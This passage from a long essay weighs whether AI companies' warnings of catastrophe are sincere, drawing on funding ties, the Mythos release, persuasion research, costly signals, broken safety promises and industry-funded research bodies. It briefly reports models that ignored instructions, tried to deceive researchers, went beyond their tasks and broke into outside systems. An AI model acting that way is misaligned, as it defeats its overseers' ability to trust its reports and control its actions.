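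On 18 November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, published a statement titled *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*. Recursive self-improvement means AI that can build better versions of itself. Some of the people most alarmed about AI are therefore among Anthropic's harshest critics.

### The money behind the field

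That split counts against the elite network claim, but solid facts also support the claim. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By the researcher Stephen McAleese's count, it had spent about $336 million on AI safety by mid-2023. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in late 2024 that it provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. That estimate excludes spending by companies and governments. Britain alone committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

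The donors had ties to the companies too. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister and now Anthropic's president. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021.

In October 2023, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on distant catastrophes and steer it towards licensing rules that would help companies close to Open Philanthropy. Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions and that the fellows work for their host offices, not for Horizon or its funders.

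Congress has relied on outside fellows for decades. Two months later, *Politico* found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also supporting a group of AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Being common doesn't make the practice healthy, because a fellow who is the only person in the office who understands the subject can shape a bill without taking orders from anyone. But in three years the fellows have not produced the federal licensing law that the critics feared.

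Because funding is concentrated, the number of organisations giving warnings overstates how many people reached that view independently. Donors tend to pick people who already share their concerns, and applicants learn what to emphasise. Funding affects even the evidence about expert opinion. AI Impacts, whose survey Alexander relies on, has received money from Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute supported another survey, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). A majority of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership.

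AI Impacts says it has little incentive to please its funders because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. A critic could reply that the money is easy to find because the funders like the results. The better defence is that AI Impacts publishes its questions and methods, so anyone can check them for bias.

If the network had manufactured the concern, experts outside it should be much less worried. They are less worried, but they don't dismiss the concern. Researchers who had hardly thought about the subject still gave a median estimate of 5 percent, compared with Kokotajlo's 80 percent and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent.

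Some warnings also came before the money. Bengio began warning of catastrophe in 2023, two years before he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with Open Philanthropy among its backers. The Future of Life Institute doesn't need Moskovitz's money, because it has its own, mostly from cryptocurrency worth about $665 million that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin donated in 2021. The institute now campaigns against a company Moskovitz invested in.

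## Do warnings of catastrophe sell AI or hide its present harms?

There is little direct evidence that warnings of catastrophe sell AI, although they clearly haven't scared investors away. They don't seem to make the public care less about present harms either. The case that they distract governments is stronger, and Britain's early spending on AI is the best example.

### Warnings and launch dates

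The marketing claim rests mostly on timing. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that in June 2026 both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public within a fortnight. After the September warnings, Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News, what the companies had to gain, and suggested that the answer may lie in the coming midterm elections and the planned stock market listings. The experts and former government evaluators she interviewed thought the companies wanted public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

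The theory that AI companies raise the alarm to sell shares fits Anthropic much better than OpenAI. In an interview published on the same day as Amodei's September essay, Altman called a listing now "ill-advised". That pushed OpenAI's listing back to 2027 at the earliest (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). If OpenAI were raising the alarm to sell shares, it would hardly postpone the sale at the same time. Anthropic continued with its listing, and had committed to $517 billion of computing in the eleven months to August.

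Suspicious timing is also easy to find. Suppose a company has six launches or funding rounds a year, and a warning looks suspicious if it comes within two weeks before or after one. If those periods don't overlap, they cover 24 weeks of the year, so about 46 percent of warnings made on random dates would look suspicious. Warnings may also cluster around launches because that is when a company has new test results, which can be alarming.

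Some critics argue more broadly that talk of extinction has drawn money into the whole industry. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers a simpler explanation for why alarm and investment rose together, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry.

### Was Mythos oversold?

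The most suspicious case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but withheld from the public because it was so good at hacking. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* quotes Anthropic's warning that the fallout for economies and national security "could be severe". Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first.

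Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then offering to sell people a shelter for $100 million, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He also conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so his opinion calls for the same skepticism as Amodei's. By September he was publicly agreeing with Amodei. His $100 million comparison is also a little unfair, because Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Anthropic was therefore giving away much of the access, although free credits are also a form of marketing.

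A better objection is that most people couldn't check Anthropic's claims. One expert, quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, said the announcement "smells overhyped" because Anthropic was describing a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. A restricted release does let a company boast with little risk of contradiction.

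Some outsiders did test it, however. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up over earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks that take many steps. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by the research group Epoch AI, covered all the public evidence the group could find. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

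Epoch AI was less sure about the other half of Anthropic's claim, that the model was much better at *finding* flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above in May. But Glasswing had paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a code library that had already been heavily audited, received one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

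Anthropic claimed a leap in two skills, and the outside evidence clearly supports one of them. Epoch AI concluded that the abilities were not just hype. That counts against the idea that Anthropic invented the danger, but even if the warning was accurate, it was probably also good advertising.

### How investors and regulators reacted

If warnings make AI look more valuable, AI shares should rise after a prominent one. On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, an index of chipmakers fell almost 6 percent in morning trading and Nvidia fell more than 3 percent, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). Alphabet and Meta, which buy the chips, rose 1 to 2 percent. This is a poor test, since oil prices and interest rates were rising that day, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares. Alphabet and Amazon, two of Anthropic's large shareholders,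 were listed, but Alphabet rose while Amazon fell.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors would hold the warnings against the companies. He thought they would mind only if the companies stopped buying computing power and training models.

Anthropic's listing in November fits his view. Its prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), from Direct Message News, reports that the company still raised $81.3 billion and that its shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price. US law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, so the warning is poor evidence of a sales technique. Investors also had a simpler reason to buy, because Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown more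 than sevenfold in seven months.

Still, Anthropic does use safety as part of its brand. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Amodei telling the audience, before he rang the opening bell at the Nasdaq, that "an obsession with safety" was in the company's DNA. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, makes the more damaging accusation that Anthropic warns the public self-improving AI could cause human extinction, while boasting of that same technology to prospective investors as a "competitive advantage". If he is right, the company was selling the capability it had warned about, but it did so by describing the benefits and not the danger.

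The warnings have also come with a lot of trouble from government. The June order against foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came three days after their launch, and Anthropic shut off both models for *all* customers to ensure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, subpoenaed both companies in October. The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the prospectus in calling for more scrutiny of the listing. Sacks had already said that the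 listing "must be paused" until someone investigated Coxon's claims.

The companies' models had broken into outside systems over the summer, which would interest a regulator even without the companies' warnings. But a firm that has publicly called its technology dangerous will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know the risks, and few marketing departments would choose to create that problem.

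The biggest gap in the evidence concerns how warnings affect customers. A good test would be to offer business buyers the same model with and without a warning and compare their orders. Without such a test, nobody can say how much of Anthropic's growth came from a frightening reputation and how much from a useful product.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made the distraction claim in Burke's report. She argued that talk of unproven threats is more comfortable for Silicon Valley than talk of data centers' environmental effects, hacking incidents, mass surveillance or war. She said of military AI that "these systems are already used to kill people". Her hacking example fits her argument poorly, because Amodei and others cite those incidents as a reason for alarm.

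In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) doesn't think it matters what the executives believe. She finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came when people of all parties were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. But that opposition had grown through three years of talk about extinction, so the warnings can't have been a very effective distraction.

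The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All were paid volunteers from the survey platform Prolific, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

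Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

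Afterwards participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how big the impact would be. The existential headlines did raise fears of catastrophe. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it went up by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The distraction claim predicts that ratings of *immediate* harms should have fallen, and these are the changes relative to the control group:

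| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(P is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they were testing dozens of hypotheses, and a few would look significant by luck.)

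Six of the seven changes are increases, although only one is clearly more than noise. The one decrease, in perceived impact in the second study, just misses the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. The larger third study didn't reproduce it, and a simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones throughout.

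This evidence is limited in two ways. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from following months of news coverage. They also rated each risk separately, so they could be more worried about one without being less worried about another. Hoes was careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

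Other research on public opinion supports this. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, present harms compete well with extinction for the public's attention.

### What governments paid attention to

Critics can accept all of this and still be right, because ministers have limited time and budgets, while people answering a survey can rate one risk as serious without rating another lower. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

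The critics' case is strongest for 2023. *Big bang, low bar* recounts how existential risk came up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Before the summit, a *Nature* editorial had asked people to stop talking about doomsday tomorrow "when AI poses risks today". Three of the summit's four opening sessions on risk were about misuse of frontier models, unpredictable advances and loss of control, while the fourth covered bias, elections, crime and inequality together.

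British spending was similarly lopsided. The government announced £10 million in February 2024 to help existing regulators deal with AI, compared with £100 million for its frontier AI taskforce. The ten-to-one ratio exaggerates the neglect, because those regulators already had staff and budgets while the taskforce was new. No one has shown that the £100 million would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. But a House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it didn't rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

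Extinction fairly quickly stopped being a main topic at the international AI summits. The 2025 meeting in Paris was called the AI Action Summit, and the 2026 meeting in New Delhi was called the AI Impact Summit. Jobs and energy use got more attention in Paris, but the biggest announcement there was €109 billion of investment in French AI. Present harms competed for attention with economic ambition at least as much as with fears of extinction.

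Governments have often dealt with both kinds of danger at once. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers of the largest models report their safety tests, and it also covered discrimination, privacy and workers. In California, Governor Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the month before he vetoed SB 1047. One of them requires developers to disclose what data they trained on, which was the first thing Gebru and her co-authors had asked for.

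Critics have a better example in Europe, where rules on present harms have been held up, though probably more by complaints about red tape than by fear of extinction. The AI Act began in 2021 as a law about present harms, with rules for AI used in hiring, policing and credit, and legislators later added duties for the most powerful models. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying many of the original rules by more than a year, citing unfinished technical standards and the burden on business.

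## Why does evidence of sincerity not end the suspicion?

Evidence of sincerity hasn't ended the suspicion because outsiders can rarely see what the companies give up, and people can think a speaker is honest and still not believe the claim. Psychologists have studied both problems since the 1950s, mostly in experiments unrelated to AI.

### Speaking against one's interest

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams ran the best-known of these experiments in 1966. Participants read an interview in which either a respected public official or a habitual criminal, Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano, argued for stricter or more lenient courts. When Napolitano argued for leniency, he persuaded nobody. When he argued for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as the official. A criminal has no selfish reason to want stricter courts, so participants apparently concluded that he had a good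 reason to argue for them.

On this evidence, a company head who pleads for regulation of his own company should be very convincing to listeners who think he is arguing against his own interests. If the participants had heard that Napolitano's rivals were about to stand trial, his plea for stricter courts would have looked self-serving. Sacks tells the public something similar about Amodei. A listener who thinks regulation shuts out startups has no reason to be impressed when AI companies ask for it. Many Americans already think the companies' proposals mainly serve the companies, so they would expect such a plea.

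The accusation of capture may also put listeners on their guard. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, cite an earlier review which concluded that people typically resist a message more if warned that the speaker means to persuade them. People also seem easier to persuade when they think the speaker isn't trying to persuade them. In a 1962 experiment described in a Macmillan psychology textbook, participants heard a recording of two graduate students that they believed was a live conversation in the next room. They changed their opinions more if they thought the students didn't know anyone was listening. Reports of what AI employees say in private might therefore persuade people whom an essay by Amodei would not.

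Speaking against the interest of one's *group* earns less trust than speaking against one's own. In *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001), 66 students read the opening of a letter about a university scholarship. They found the writer, a Black student named Bill Johnston, more trustworthy when he argued that another finalist deserved the scholarship than when he argued for himself. In other versions, the scholarships would go to a whole group. Johnston surprised readers when he favoured the children of alumni over minority students, but they didn't trust him more for it. Petty and colleagues suggest that disloyalty to a group cancels out the credit for selflessness.

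Amodei wants limits on his whole industry, including his own company, so his case falls somewhere between the two. Gavin Baker's complaint that Amodei was making business harder for everyone is partly a charge of disloyalty. But in a second experiment, people examined arguments more closely when speakers went against their own group. This helps a speaker with good arguments, even if it doesn't make people like him more.

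### Honest but not believed

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found a deeper problem in 1978. Participants read about a small western town whose main employer was polluting the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of a fast, expensive clean-up. Some participants learned that he had worked with either industrial or environmental interests. Others learned that his audience was either company workers or environmentalists and tourism businesses.

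When a lawyer told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants thought him insincere and his speech didn't persuade them. When he had an environmental past, they thought him sincere, but he was still less persuasive than a lawyer with an industrial past who gave the same speech. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) distinguishes two biases that participants suspected. A speaker with a reporting bias doesn't say what he believes, while one with a knowledge bias does, but his background has distorted his beliefs.

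Most evidence that people who warn about AI are sincere answers only the first suspicion. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows that he wasn't saying what his employer wanted to hear. Amodei's 2013 debate about superintelligence shows that he didn't invent the danger to sell Claude. But neither fact is evidence against a knowledge bias, and the second may make that bias look worse, because a man who has worried about superintelligence since 2013 could be seeing the danger everywhere.

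Two studies of scientists found that people can think better of a researcher without being more inclined to believe what he reports. In *When research is me-search*, just over 300 people read about a researcher who did or didn't disclose being personally affected by the topic under study. The disclosure raised average trust in the researcher from 4.66 to 4.92. The credibility of the findings rose from 4.04 to 4.15, which could easily be chance. In *No harm in being self-corrective*, a researcher who criticised his own earlier work came across as kinder and more honest, but not more credible. Announcing reforms did increase his credibility. If people judge executives at all similarly, executives will gain less credibility by confessing their fears than by changing what they do.

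How much this matters depends on the audience. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave people a message with either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Those who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. Those who didn't expect to discuss it were swayed by the speaker's likability. Few American voters rank AI among their top issues, so most are probably like the second group when they hear Altman or Amodei.

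The effect of distrusting a speaker can also wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave people identical articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. At first, readers discounted the articles from untrustworthy sources, but weeks later many had separated the content from its source and accepted it. Later researchers found this "sleeper effect" only under certain conditions. It might still help explain why so many Americans distrust AI leaders yet share their fear.

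### What a costly act adds

A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would rarely find it worth the price. Some arithmetic shows how much more it can achieve than a warning. Suppose a listener starts with even odds that a company is sincere, and otherwise thinks it strategic, meaning that it will say whatever pays. If 90 percent of sincere companies and 60 percent of strategic ones would warn of catastrophe, then after a warning the chance that the company is sincere is

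0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60 percent

The second row of the table describes an act that 30 percent of sincere companies would take but only 3 percent of strategic ones would. The last column is for a sceptic who starts out thinking a company has a 10 percent chance of being sincere. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| What the company does | Sincere companies that would do it | Strategic companies that would do it | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 10% |
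| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warns of catastrophe | 90% | 60% | 60% | 14% |
| Makes a real sacrifice | 30% | 3% | 91% | 53% |
| Makes a sacrifice that is cheap or easy to fake | 30% | 20% | 60% | 14% |

How strongly an act indicates sincerity depends only on how many times likelier sincere companies are to do it than strategic ones. Sincere companies are 1.5 times as likely as strategic ones to warn, but ten times as likely to make the real sacrifice. If a company doesn't make the sacrifice, the listener's belief that it is sincere falls only from 50 to 42 percent, because most sincere companies wouldn't make it either.

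In the third row, sincere companies behave exactly as they do in the second, but strategic companies now find the act worth imitating, so it is no better evidence of sincerity than talk. *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, a study of economic games, describes how this happens. Selfish people can be generous to win trust that they will exploit later. People also tend to be more generous when they know that others will hear about it, and AI companies usually publicize their sacrifices.

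### The shelved model and the delayed one

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and people expected it to be much better at working without human help than its predecessor.

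Giving up a finished product is a sacrifice, but many strategic companies would have done the same. A carmaker that finds a fault in the brakes will hold back the car for fear of lawsuits. OpenAI also had other models to sell in the meantime. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision is decent evidence that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a launch, but weaker evidence that its leaders fear extinction.

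Anthropic's delay is a better signal in one respect, because the company risks losing much of its lead. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up nearly half its lead. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

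Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies had paused some training over the summer, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several. They did so after their models had broken into outside systems or taken other unauthorised actions, and almost any company would have paused to investigate that. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the November delay. If so, fewer companies acting strategically would have chosen that delay than the summer pauses.

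But outsiders have to take most of this on trust. They can't check whether Anthropic was otherwise ready to start in November, or whether its computers sat idle or did other profitable work. Customers lose nothing for now, because the existing models stay on sale. The delay was mainly meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Those weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company with no fear of catastrophe would want to protect them too. However, Anthropic now has public shareholders, and American law punishes companies that mislead investors, so inventing a delay would be riskier than it was a year ago.

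An earlier sacrifice was even harder to see. Amodei recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. The delay may have been very expensive, since ChatGPT became famous first. But the public heard about it afterwards, and from Amodei himself, whose sincerity was in question.

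The companies also keep building. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said of an earlier Anthropic proposal for a global slowdown, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down". He thought Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead". Anthropic itself had written that a pause would need a credible way for companies to show they had slowed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding for itself.

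Some critics would not accept even a large and visible sacrifice as evidence of sincerity. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats Anthropic's limits on military use of its models as a way to gain a reputation for responsibility and strengthen its market position. That may be right, but a person who explains every sacrifice this way assumes that strategic companies are just as likely to make one as sincere companies are, so no sacrifice could change that person's mind. It is fairer to ask whether the reputation was plausibly worth what the company gave up.

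### Promises the companies changed

People judge new promises by whether earlier ones were kept, and the companies' record is poor. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. *Fortune* later reported that the team never received close to that much. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

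Google signed a set of safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, including promises of transparency. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a safety report, and did not publish one until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them.

The most awkward case is Anthropic, whose 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if a model's abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that no longer made such a firm promise, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on. Nine months later it voluntarily delayed a model. The promise was potentially better evidence of sincerity than the delay, because outsiders could have checked Anthropic's conduct against a rule it had published in advance.

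Changing a promise isn't always dishonest. Nobody in 2023 knew what the models of 2026 would be like, and a company that publishes its changes is easier to hold to account than one that quietly ignores its policy. Anthropic now asks for a law for the same reason it gave for the change. But the change in February is evidence of how the company will act under pressure, because it didn't hold to the rule when competition made that difficult, which is when a promise matters.

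In a 1993 study, the psychologist Paul Slovic asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear power plant. Bad news generally reduced trust far more than good news raised it. One explanation is that an accident is a specific, visible event, while good management mostly means that nothing happens. The only good news that had a large effect was the creation of a local board with legal authority to shut the plant.

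The same imbalance probably hurts AI companies. Months of uneventful training don't make headlines the way a model breaking into another company's systems does. Slovic's students may also have believed the bad news more readily because they already disliked nuclear power. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people who already trusted an industry judged information about its companies more favourably. If that applies to AI, the same delay will reassure Anthropic's admirers and look like a stunt to everyone else.

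### Party loyalty

Party loyalty can have a similar effect. In experiments that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, liberal students supported a harsh welfare policy if they heard that Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported a generous one if they heard that Republicans did. Both groups generally denied that the parties had influenced them.

Anthropic has acquired a political reputation, especially among Republicans. A Republican who sees the company as an ally of the Democrats can explain anything it does as partisan, including a costly delay. But the parties are more divided over the company than over safety measures, since Republicans support outside review of powerful AI systems almost as widely as Democrats do.

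### The limits of disclosure

Companies could admit that they have something to gain, as Anthropic's prospectus does at length, but Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in 2005 how this can backfire. People in their study estimated the value of coins in a jar they had seen briefly from a distance, with a suggestion from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

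Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimators weren't told about this incentive, and about $24 when they were. Disclosure made the estimators more suspicious, and they guessed about $6 below the advice, compared with $3 without disclosure. But the advice had risen by $4, so their guesses still rose from about $17 to $18 and became less accurate. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or because they felt freer to mislead people who had been told. The estimators knew that the advice was biased upward, but not by how much.

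People who know more can make a different mistake, which is to let a study's funding count against it just as much when the study is rigorous. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. They varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health, or no funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high after an industry-funded trial as after a government-funded one. The drop was about the same for rigorous trials as for sloppy ones.

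A summary of a trial can't show whether the sponsor withheld other trials with worse results. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, overlooked this problem when he argued that doctors should judge a trial by its design and data. Still, if doctors distrust good and bad research equally, a sponsor has little reason to pay for good research. AI companies face the same difficulty when they publish safety tests of their own models, because few readers can tell a careful test from a careless one when both come from a company with something to sell.

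### Does it matter who gives the AI warning?

Researchers could test how much the speaker matters by attributing the same AI warning to different people, such as Amodei, Bengio and a government scientist, and comparing how many readers believe each version. Nobody seems to have published a good experiment of this kind. The Engagious focus groups come closest, but they weren't a controlled comparison of speakers.

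A small Harvard study shows that a speaker from outside the AI companies can change minds, at least when the audience is sympathetic. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent.

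The median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose between wide ranges such as 40–60 percent, so a few switches could move the median by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. Newcomers moved most, with 9 of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them.

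These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and there was no control group. They may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous. Soares also co-wrote the study with the event's moderator, Greg Kestin. Since everyone heard the same speaker, the result can't show whether his independence from the AI companies made any difference.

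Winning the public's trust might work against what the companies now ask for. In the 2023 American survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed, people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing AI down or banning some of it, while people who trusted the government were more inclined to. The survey can't show that trust caused the difference, but if it did, an executive who convinced people of his good character might make them less likely to see the need for a law.

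## Can a safety body paid for by industry be believed?

A safety body can take industry's money and still be credible if the companies can't choose its questions or suppress its findings. Car makers helped pay for air pollution research that American regulators have relied on for decades. Cigarette makers paid for research that a federal judge later described as public relations. The owners of nuclear power plants pay for inspections of their own plants and have won the regulator's confidence, though they don't let the public see the ratings. AI evaluators also need funding, and these cases suggest which arrangements should worry people.

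### Two funders who distrusted each other

In 1977 Congress made vehicle companies test the health effects of their emissions. The companies were on poor terms with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions*, from the Health Effects Institute (HEI), calls the outcome "dueling, defensive science". EPA's head and the industry's chief executives agreed there must be a better way, and HEI opened in 1980.

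EPA usually provides half of HEI's core funding, and makers of vehicles and engines provide the other half. EPA's share came to $25 million for 2015–2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). An independent board runs HEI. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor President Nixon had fired for pursuing the Watergate tapes. One committee of scientists chooses studies by open competition. A second committee, which has no part in that choice, reviews the finished studies and publishes its criticisms alongside them. HEI publishes results whether or not they suit the funders, and it doesn't recommend policies.

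Under these rules a car maker that dislikes a finding can complain or stop paying, but it can't keep the finding secret. HEI has also published corrections that weakened the case for regulation. In 2002 researchers at Johns Hopkins University discovered that the default settings of a statistics program had inflated their HEI-funded estimate of how much daily deaths rise with particle pollution. The estimate fell from 0.41 percent to 0.27 percent for each extra 10 micrograms per cubic metre, and HEI published the new analysis the following year.

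### Rechecking the Six Cities study

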